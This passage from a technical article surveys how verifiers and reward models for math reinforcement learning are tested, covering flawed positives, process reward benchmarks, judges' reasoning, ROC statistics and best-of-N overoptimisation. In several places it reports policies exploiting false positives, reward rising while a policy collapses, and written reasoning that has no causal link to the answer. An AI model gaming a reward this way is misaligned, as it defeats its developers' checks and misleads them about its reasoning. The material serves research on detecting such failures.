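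Ding and colleagues then tried giving flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The policy improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024. They concluded that flawed positives help a weak policy get started but hold back a stronger one. Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1.

Because GRPO compares solutions within a group, its treatment of flawed positives changes automatically with the makeup of the group. A flawed positive has an advantage of +0.30 in a group with two sound solutions, two flawed positives and four wrong answers, but −0.71 in a group with five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer. The advantage becomes negative when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

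*Curing "Miracle Steps"* instead rewarded each solution with a score from 0 to 10, which a reward model based on a list of criteria for that problem. Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Much of the benefit came from solving more problems. The human labels suggest a smaller change in the quality of the correct answers. Annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the policy trained on final answers, and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the policy trained on the criteria.

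Rewarding answers can also leave the written reasoning with little connection to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at each point and measured the probability it then gave to its eventual answer. Their measure of causal importance is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

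Here *p*ₖ is the probability after the first *k* of *T* tokens, and JS measures how much two probabilities differ. If the model's answer is already fixed before it starts to reason, every *p*ₖ is close to *p*_T and the score is close to zero. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and question together.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

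Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid, so these results do not show how often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning. They do show a limit on what a reward model can judge by reading a solution, because a policy may write sound steps that it did not use to reach its answer. Yu and colleagues improved scores on both measures by first training on a small set of good worked solutions, or by adding the measures to the reward.

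### Can a reward model find the first mistake?

A reward model that scores individual steps can still miss a lucky answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, sorted a model's solutions by whether the reasoning was sound and whether the answer was correct. Two process reward models gave lucky guesses about as much reward as sound, correct solutions. They gave sound reasoning with a wrong answer about as little reward as unsound reasoning with a wrong answer. One of the two was trained on the human step labels in PRM800K.

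*Curing "Miracle Steps"* tested how well three kinds of scorer find solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged solutions that are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed solutions that get flagged). A process reward model scored 0.38, a small language model with the list of flaws in its prompt scored 0.55, and the reward model with criteria for each problem scored 0.69. Of the solutions this last model gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were still flawed.

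A first-error test examines this ability more closely by giving the model a solution divided into steps and asking it to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Steps after the first error are harder to label. If a solution finds *x* = 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but give wrong results.

One ProcessBench problem is to find the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos 28° instead of cos 152°. This error is in the third step, so a model gets credit only for naming that step, not for rejecting the solution because of a later one.

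ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed on its label, and they consulted up to five experts to reach that agreement. They discarded about 30% of the candidate solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

The benchmark's F1 score differs from the one above. It is the harmonic mean of *a*, the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and *b*, the share of sound solutions that it accepts:

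$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K located the first error in 48.0% of flawed solutions to MATH problems and accepted 90.1% of sound ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 / (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6, while their ordinary average is 69.1. A model that accepted every solution would average 50 but have an F1 of zero.

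The next table gives F1 scores from ProcessBench. Those for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
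| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

These scores are from 2024 and early 2025, but researchers still use the benchmark. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new process reward model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part, though the older model had the best overall result in that comparison.

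First-error tests suit solutions that proceed without backtracking. A reasoning model may write "1 + 1 = 3, wait" and then correct itself, so the tester has to decide whether a corrected mistake counts as an error.

### Step labels made by finishing the solution

Math-Shepherd's low scores may come partly from its training labels. Human step labels are expensive, so its developers generated labels automatically. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that they estimated the probability of reaching the correct final answer from each step. They did this by having a language model complete the solution several times from that step and counting how many of these completions, or rollouts, ended in the right answer.

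The resulting label measures whether the completion model can still reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. Suppose a developer samples eight completions and labels a step correct if at least one succeeds. On a hard problem, a completion from a correct step might succeed 20% of the time. All eight would then fail 17% of the time, and the correct step would be labelled incorrect. A completion from an incorrect step might still succeed 10% of the time, because the model corrects the mistake, makes another that cancels it, or reproduces a memorised answer. At least one of the eight would then succeed 57% of the time, and the incorrect step would be labelled correct.

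Using the share of successful completions avoids the strict cutoff, but eight samples are often too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from 10%. More samples would help, but the labels would still depend on the completion model. A stronger model would recover from more mistakes and finish more correct solutions, so the same step could get a different label. Zheng and colleagues add that completions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning corrupt the labels most on hard problems, where they are more likely.

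Zheng and colleagues' model, trained on human labels, beat Math-Shepherd by 25 points on average. It also beat two other models trained in roughly the same way as Math-Shepherd. Those two started from Llama 3.1, whereas Zheng and colleagues started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also reports a very low F1 for a model trained on machine-made labels, one of several trained under a shared set-up.

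### Harder problems and stronger writers

*PRMBench* (2025) tests reward models on every step, not only on the first error. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model inserted particular types of error into solutions, and people checked the results. The error types fall under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Simplicity is worth testing because a process reward model can reward a policy for needless steps. Inserting errors gives precise labels, but the errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes on its own.

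In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used errors that arose naturally in strong models' solutions. They collected 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and marked 780 of the steps incorrect. Open-ended problems make up 78.5% of the samples, so a judge usually cannot rely on knowing the final answer.

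The table compares first-error scores on the two benchmarks. Its last column gives Youden's index for judging single steps, calculated from the balanced accuracy that Pandit and colleagues report. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps judged correct and the share of incorrect steps judged incorrect.

| Judge | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 | *J* on single steps, Hard2Verify |
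|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 | 0.09 |

Weak language-model judges failed by accepting nearly everything. Judging by its scores, Llama accepted about 98% of correct steps and 90% of incorrect ones. In one case, the judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which Gemini's solution made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The human annotator pointed out the gap. These scores date from October 2025, so newer models may do better. But a developer who chose Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B for its ProcessBench score would have had little idea how it would handle olympiad proofs.

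A kind of judge that is too lenient on one set of problems can be too strict on another. Ding and colleagues built a test from the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers and found that many models had high recall but low precision, rejecting solutions over trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

How a tester runs the judge also affects its score. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 label every step and took the first one it marked wrong, its F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's F1 from 45.2 to 33.6. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its F1 on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference. If the developer can run the judge only with short reasoning during training, a score from long reasoning is a poor guide to how well it will perform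 there.

When the three models that wrote the solutions judged their own work, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a judge that accepted every step would be right on exactly the share of steps that were correct, so beating that share shows only that the models judge better than they would by accepting every step.

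### Is the judge right for the right reason?

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so a tester can check both the reasons and the verdict. Suppose a judge rejects Tim's solution, which gives 42, because it has no headings. The verdict is right, but a policy trained with this judge can learn to add headings and keep the mistake. Most of the direct evidence on this problem comes from general preference tasks rather than mathematics.

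Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call a right verdict with a wrong reason "spurious correctness". In one of their examples, a user's presentation has gone badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but gives its bullet points as the reason. The spurious rate is

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts whose reasons do not match the reference}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

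Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy on RewardBench 2. They then used each in PPO to train Qwen3-8B, giving a reward of 1 when the judge preferred the policy's response to a reference response, and −1 otherwise.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Spurious rate among correct verdicts | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdict and matching reason | 70.2% | 56.0% |
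| Policy trained against the judge | Improved | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so the collapse was not visible in the reward curve. The comparison shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a serious difference between judges. The judges also differ in size and training, so the spurious rate may not have caused the collapse.

Across all the judges they used for training, Lai and colleagues report correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's accuracy on three benchmarks and the policy's later performance. The share of verdicts with both the right choice and a matching reason had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap depends on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores for the six Qwen3 judges give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure, so checking reasons still looks useful.

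Training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. Lai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B as judges. They rewarded one for correct verdicts and the other only when the verdict was correct and the reason matched. The policy columns describe Qwen3-8B after training against each judge. The average covers eight benchmarks.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, RewardBench 2 | Spurious rate | Policy's average score | Policy on AIME 2025 |
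|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Policy before training) | – | – | 53.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 87.9% | 20.1% | 59.1 | 64.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 29.0% | 59.4 | 64.8 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 14.6% | 61.7 | 67.2 |

The policies improved mainly on conversation benchmarks. None of the three beat the original model on AIME 2025, so the better judge only reduced the decline in mathematics performance.

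The measure also depends heavily on one language model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, its spurious rate on RewardBench 2 was 1.7%, the lowest of any model. This may partly be because its reasons were compared with ones it had written itself. For RewardBench 2, Gemini also received the correct verdict first, with instructions to justify it, so a reference reason could itself be a justification made up after the fact. People checked Gemini's matching on 53 examples and mostly agreed with it (F1 of 0.90), but that check assumed the reference reasons were correct.

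In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with reasons that people had written. GPT-5 split the human reasons into separate points, and another model counted how many of them appeared among a judge's five main reasons. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the better response, but o3 found three of the four human reasons, including the missing product name and the broken length limit. o3-mini found none of them and instead praised emoji and clear labels.

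Across the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. Using a different model to match the reasons barely changed the scores (*R*² = 0.983), so this measure depends less on the choice of grader. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the points that human annotators wrote down. A judge can have a good reason that no annotator wrote down, so this figure doesn't measure how often judges reason badly.

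In mathematics, the position of the first mistake can serve as the reference reason. Ding and colleagues used it to train their detector of flawed positives. The detector earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. When it correctly flagged a flawed positive, its reward was reduced by the number of steps between the predicted and true errors, divided by the total number of steps. If the mistake is in step 3 of 10 and the detector places it in step 7, the reward falls from 1 to 0.6. This discourages correct verdicts reached by guessing, and a wrong location is easier to recognise than a bad explanation. However, the error positions in the training data came from the language model Qwen3-32B, so the detector could still learn that model's mistakes.

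## Which error rates should be measured, and on how many examples?

After a reward model scores a set of labelled solutions, the tester computes error rates from the scores. Which error rates matter depends on how training will use the scores. The reliability of those rates depends largely on the number of problems in the test, which is often much smaller than the number of solutions.

### From scores to a ROC curve

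Suppose a reward model scores ten solutions. The five correct ones get 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.40. The five incorrect ones get 0.999, 0.65, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The one that gets 0.999 is a fluent mistake like Tim's 42. The verifier accepts every solution that scores at or above a threshold.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.93 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
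| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. Random scores would follow the diagonal between those corners. Rad and colleagues point out that Youden's index is the height of the curve above that diagonal. Here the index peaks at a threshold of 0.70.

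The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a tester can calculate it by counting pairs. The ten solutions form 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct one scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 18/25, or 0.72.

Ties count as half a win. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses this definition to check whether a single number in a test item reveals that the item is flawed. A tester could use it to check whether token counts reveal which solutions are incorrect. Ties are common when a language-model judge gives whole-number marks. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) had their judges mark each answer from 0 to 10 five times and averaged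 the marks to get a finer scale.

### Does the training use a threshold?

If training gives a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the developer needs the TPR and FPR at that threshold. The AUC is less useful, because it also covers thresholds that training will never use.

GRPO can also use the raw scores, with no threshold. Because it measures each score against the rest of the group, adding 0.3 to every score for one problem changes nothing. Only the order and relative spacing of the scores within each problem affect training. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

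| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Problem B | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With raw scores, the correct solution to each problem has an advantage of +1 and the incorrect one has −1, as with a perfect verifier. With a threshold of 0.6, the verifier accepts both solutions to A and neither solution to B, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing.

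The AUC for all four solutions together is 0.75, because the correct solution to B scores lower than the incorrect solution to A. Training on raw scores never compares those two solutions. A developer who plans to train this way should calculate the AUC for each problem and average the results, which gives 1 here. A developer who plans to use a threshold also needs the scores to be comparable across problems.

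### Why a single overall rate can mislead

The same issue affects the TPR and FPR. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in each half.

| | TPR | FPR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Hard problems | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| All problems | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so its updates don't depend on the overall *J* of 0.35. Training would favour incorrect solutions on the hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn, even though the overall figure suggests that it would work, only more slowly than with a perfect verifier.

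A verifier can even get a good overall *J* without being able to judge any solution. For example, it might accept every solution to an easy problem and reject every solution to a hard one. If the test has equal numbers of solutions to easy and hard problems, and 80% of the easy-problem solutions and 20% of the hard-problem solutions are correct, the verifier's TPR is 0.8, its FPR is 0.2 and its *J* is 0.6. But it treats all solutions to the same problem alike, so *J* within each problem is zero and the policy would learn nothing.

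Error rates can vary widely with problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. An average of the two rates would not be accurate for either group.

Difficulty should be defined for a particular policy. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) counts a problem as hard if Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the solutions, solves it less than 20% of the time, and reports the AUC for hard problems separately. The rates also need measuring again if the policy changes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) notes that the AUC on a policy's own outputs can fall as the policy improves, even though the verifier has not become worse.

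Results for a single problem are usually too noisy to interpret alone. With four correct and four incorrect solutions, a measured *J* of 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.5. Grouping problems by difficulty gives usable figures, although the hardest group will always have few correct solutions. At a 5% success rate, a developer needs about 2,000 samples to collect 100 correct solutions.

### Why heavy selection depends on the strictest thresholds

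Dorner and colleagues worked out how the ROC curve determines the accuracy of solutions selected by an imperfect verifier. In rejection sampling, a developer samples solutions to a question until one scores above a threshold. If a share π of the policy's solutions are correct, the accuracy of the accepted ones is

$$\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\pi)}$$

This is also the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Raising the threshold makes both rates smaller, and what matters is the ratio between them. For a curve that starts at zero, the accuracy under ever stricter selection approaches

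$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

where *s* is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, near zero false positives. Best-of-N has the same limit as N grows. If the policy solves the question 20% of the time, reaching 95% accuracy takes a slope of 76, meaning that at the strictest thresholds the verifier accepts correct solutions at 76 times the rate of incorrect ones. The accuracy can reach 100% only if some correct solutions outscore every incorrect one.

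The AUC does not determine this slope. For example, two reward models, A and B, could both have an AUC of 0.70. At any strict threshold, A accepts correct solutions at three times the rate of incorrect ones. B scores 40% of correct solutions above every incorrect one but can't distinguish the rest from incorrect ones. The table applies Dorner and colleagues' best-of-N formula to a policy that is right 20% of the time.

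| Solutions sampled | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 34% | 38% |
| 16 | 43% | 77% |
| 64 | 43% | 99.6% |

With two samples, the accuracy depends only on the AUC and the policy's success rate, so A and B are tied. A developer who tried only small numbers of samples could not have predicted the gap at 64. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, accuracy with few samples does not predict accuracy with many. In their experiments on one GSM8K question, the verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers with few samples, but a gap opened as the number grew.

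More samples can also lower accuracy, but only if the ROC curve is steeper somewhere in the middle than at its start. This would happen with the ten scores above because the highest belongs to an incorrect solution. With enough samples, that solution would always be selected, even though the AUC is 0.72.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds the accuracy lost to false positives when a developer picks at random among the accepted solutions. Compared with a verifier that has the same TPR and no false positives, the loss is at most the number of samples times the average FPR. If the FPR is 1%, that is at most 4 percentage points for four samples, but the bound is uninformative for 100 samples or more. Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of samples is often below 10 when false positives are penalised.

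### Precision or Youden's index?

A developer who has to set a threshold can aim for the highest *J* or for high precision, which usually means rejecting more correct solutions. The theory of Rad and colleagues supports maximising *J*, because *J* determines the direction of learning, but the results on heavy selection support high precision.

The two theories make very different predictions for the same verifier. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the reward is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best possible policy approaches rejection sampling as the penalty for drift shrinks to zero. They suggest that imperfect verifiers may limit reinforcement learning as they limit selection. With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a policy that is right 5% of the time, rejection sampling would be right about 14% of the time. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the policy will eventually be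 right every time, because *J* is positive (0.6).

The difference comes from what each theory assumes about errors. Rad and colleagues treat every incorrect solution as having a 30% chance of passing, so correct solutions earn more on average and eventually replace incorrect ones. Dorner and colleagues treat the score as a fixed property of the solution. Some incorrect solutions pass every time and earn as much as correct ones, so the reward does not remove them. Most reward models give the same solution the same score, which fits the second assumption better. But Dorner and colleagues analyse one question at a time, while what a real policy learns on one problem affects its answers to others. This may be why the persistent false positives in Zhang's experiment with weak unit tests did so little harm.

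Even for random errors, *J* alone does not determine the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect solutions. In Rad and colleagues' theory, that gap is *J*/σ, and σ depends on how many solutions the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a strict reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a *J* of 0.59. The incorrect solutions in that test were artificially corrupted, so the FPR may be higher on real ones. The table compares AceMath-7B-RM with the lenient verifier from the previous example.

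| Share of solutions correct | Strict: gap | Strict: precision | Lenient: gap | Lenient: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.71 | 62% | 1.28 | 14% |
| 50% | 1.27 | 97% | 1.22 | 75% |
| 90% | 1.18 | 99.6% | 1.64 | 96% |

The two verifiers have almost the same *J*, but the strict one gives the stronger signal when correct solutions are rare, and the lenient one does when they are common. The advantage of strictness is smaller in small groups, because many of them contain no accepted solution. In groups of eight with 5% of solutions correct, the gap is about 1.46 for the strict verifier and 1.16 for the lenient one. Precision also depends on the policy as well as the verifier, as the table shows. Precision measured on a test set where half the solutions are correct is a poor guide to precision when training on hard problems, so a tester should report the TPR and FPR and calculate precision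 at the policy's own success rate.

Experiments have not settled whether precision or *J* matters more. In Rad and colleagues' runs with a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, but the policy was wrong 87% of the time, and strictness should help in that condition. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues flipped correct and incorrect verdicts at the same rate, which lowers precision and *J* together, so their effects can't be separated. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier stalled at a best reward of 0.704, while training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871, but the two verifiers could differ in both precision and *J*.

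A stronger reason to favour precision is that a policy can learn to exploit false positives. Wrongly rejecting a correct solution slows learning, but it doesn't reward a mistake. A strict threshold is therefore safer for hard problems and long training runs, as long as the verifier still accepts enough correct solutions to give most groups a signal.

### How many solutions does a test need?

If the solutions are independent, the standard error of *J* is

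$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_{\text{correct}}} + \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_{\text{incorrect}}}}$$

For a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, measured on 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, the standard error of *J* is 0.055. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so *J* is 0.60 ± 0.11. Narrowing the interval to ± 0.05 takes about 460 solutions of each kind, and ± 0.02 takes about 2,900.

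The formula fails when the test finds no errors, because it then gives an uncertainty of zero. If the true FPR is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when *f* is about 1%, so a clean result on 300 incorrect solutions rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

Even a 1% FPR matters during training. If the policy samples 64 incorrect solutions to a problem, a verifier with that FPR will accept at least one of them 47% of the time. When only one solution is accepted, GRPO reinforces it very strongly, even if it is wrong. Lowering the upper limit on the FPR to 0.01% would require testing the verifier on about 30,000 incorrect solutions without a single false positive.

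Choosing the threshold also requires separate data. If a tester picks the threshold with the highest *J* and reports *J* on the same solutions, the result will be too high, because the choice partly fits chance variation in those solutions. *Give Up to Get More* sets its threshold on one set of problems, measures the rates on others, and repeats this for 20 random splits.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) shows how many examples are needed to guarantee a limit on false rejections. It set thresholds for judging proofs from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. To be 90% confident of rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, a binomial calculation allows the threshold to reject at most one of the 100. With fewer than 45 valid solutions, even a threshold that rejected none of them would not give this guarantee.

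The paper compared two scores. In plain voting, a language model judged each solution 16 times, and the score was the number of votes to reject it. At least two of the 100 valid solutions must have received 16 votes to reject, so the threshold had to be above 16. Voting therefore couldn't reject any solution, and it accepted all 58 invalid test solutions. In the paper's own method, the model proposed specific errors and then voted on whether each was substantial. This method rejected 45 of the 58 invalid test solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, which gives a *J* of 0.74 ± 0.12.

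Collecting more votes on the same solution does not replace testing more solutions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated votes on one solution are not independent. Using different judges helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that votes from nine leading models are equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Why the number of problems matters more

A verifier's errors on solutions to the same problem are not independent. For example, if a rule-based verifier can't parse a reference answer, it will reject every correct solution to that problem. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 when errors on one solution are unrelated to errors on the others, and 1 when the verifier errs on all the solutions to a problem or on none. Gupta and Joshi cite a value of 0.53 for answer checkers across eight solutions per problem, though some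 of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

With *m* solutions per problem and a correlation of ρ, the number of solutions has to be divided by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

to get the equivalent number of independent ones. For eight solutions and a correlation of 0.53, the divisor is 4.71. A test with 800 solutions to 100 problems is then worth about 170 independent solutions. Even an unlimited number of solutions to those problems would be worth only about 189, so a tester with a fixed labelling budget should add problems first.

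This can change a conclusion. If the 300 incorrect solutions that produced no false positives came in groups of eight, they would provide only as much information as about 64 independent solutions, and the upper limit on the FPR would be nearly 5% instead of 1%. If the 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions in the earlier example came from only 25 problems, the interval for *J* would widen from ± 0.11 to roughly ± 0.17, assuming the same correlation for both rates.

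The correlation will differ between verifiers, so a borrowed value is useful mainly for planning. After collecting the data, a tester can calculate a 95% confidence interval for *J* by resampling the problems. The tester draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the solutions to each one, recalculates *J*, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

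### Can a test guarantee that training is safe?

*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tries to turn such intervals into a guarantee about training. Each verifier verdict leads to a proposed update that would make a solution more or less likely. An update is harmful if the correct label would have led to the opposite update. The method applies an update if the verifier's score is high enough, sends doubtful cases to another verifier, and discards the rest. Coverage is the share of proposed updates that the method applies.

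The certificate states, with a chosen confidence, that the harmful share of the applied updates is at most ρ (a risk limit here, not a correlation). A rule for choosing updates passes if its results on *n* labelled calibration records satisfy

$$C(\rho - R) \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *C* is the measured coverage, *R* is the measured harmful share, *k* is the number of rules under comparison and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. If no rule passes, the method applies no updates at all. The guarantee is then true but empty, since the policy learns nothing.

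The method discards a large share of updates. When the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B trained on every proposed update for GSM8K, 9.1% of the updates were harmful. The full method reduced this to 7.0% but discarded 59% of the updates. Without the additional verifier, the method discarded 68%, and 7.5% of those it kept were harmful. Accuracy still rose from 70.5% with every update to 74.1% with the full method.

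These numbers would also be very hard to certify. The next table shows what the formula gives for the full method's results at 95% confidence, with only one rule under comparison.

| Calibration records | Lowest harmful share the bound could guarantee |
|---|---|
| 512 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 113,000 | 8% |

Hu and colleagues set a limit of 8% and list 512 calibration examples for GSM8K. With one record per example, the bound could not have met that limit at that coverage, even if no update had been harmful. They report that the certificate was satisfied in 57 of 60 runs, which is hard to explain unless each example supplied hundreds of records or "satisfied" refers only to the measured share.

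A bound based on counting harmful updates is tighter. If 15 of 211 applied updates are harmful, the binomial upper bound on the harmful rate is about 11%, assuming the updates are independent. Even under that assumption, the bound is above the 8% limit.

A certificate also applies only under the conditions of its calibration data. When Hu and colleagues reused their GSM8K certificate on SVAMP, another set of school word problems, 10.7% of the applied updates were harmful, above the 8% limit. Recalibrating on SVAMP lowered the share to 7.4% but required new labelled examples. Any change to the verifier or to the policy's solutions would also require new examples.

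## How can errors that appear only under optimisation be found in advance?

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are wrong solutions that get the reward model's top score. A test of 200 outputs will contain about two of them, and 13% of such tests will contain none. Best-of-N selection finds them far more often. If the reward model chooses among 64 solutions, it will pick one of these wrong solutions about 47% of the time, because that is how often the 64 include at least one.

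This assumes that every problem has the same 1% error rate. If the overrated solutions all belonged to one problem in 100, best-of-64 would fail only on that problem. A test with one or two solutions per problem can't distinguish a nearly harmless reward model from one that fails on half the problems under selection.

### Best-of-N as a rehearsal

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N solutions, optimises against a reward model without training anything. The developer needs problems with reference answers, a pool of solutions from the policy, and a reward model score for each solution. The developer then plots the true accuracy of the selected solutions against N. Plotting the reward model's own score would not reveal its errors, because the highest of N scores tends to rise with N however bad the reward model is.

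For example, suppose 40% of the policy's solutions are correct, 59% are wrong with low scores, and 1% are wrong with the highest scores of all. The selected solution is correct if the N samples include a correct one and no overrated one, which has a probability of

$$0.99^N - 0.59^N$$

| N | Selected solution is correct | Selected solution is overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 4 | 84% | 4% |
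| 8 | 91% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

This reward model ranks 98% of pairs correctly, and a developer who stopped at N = 8 would see only improvement. The warning sign is the decline after the peak, which appears only at larger N. Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern with a real verifier, whose picks got worse when it chose from more than about 400 solutions. A curve that is still rising at the largest N tested could still peak and fall at a larger N.

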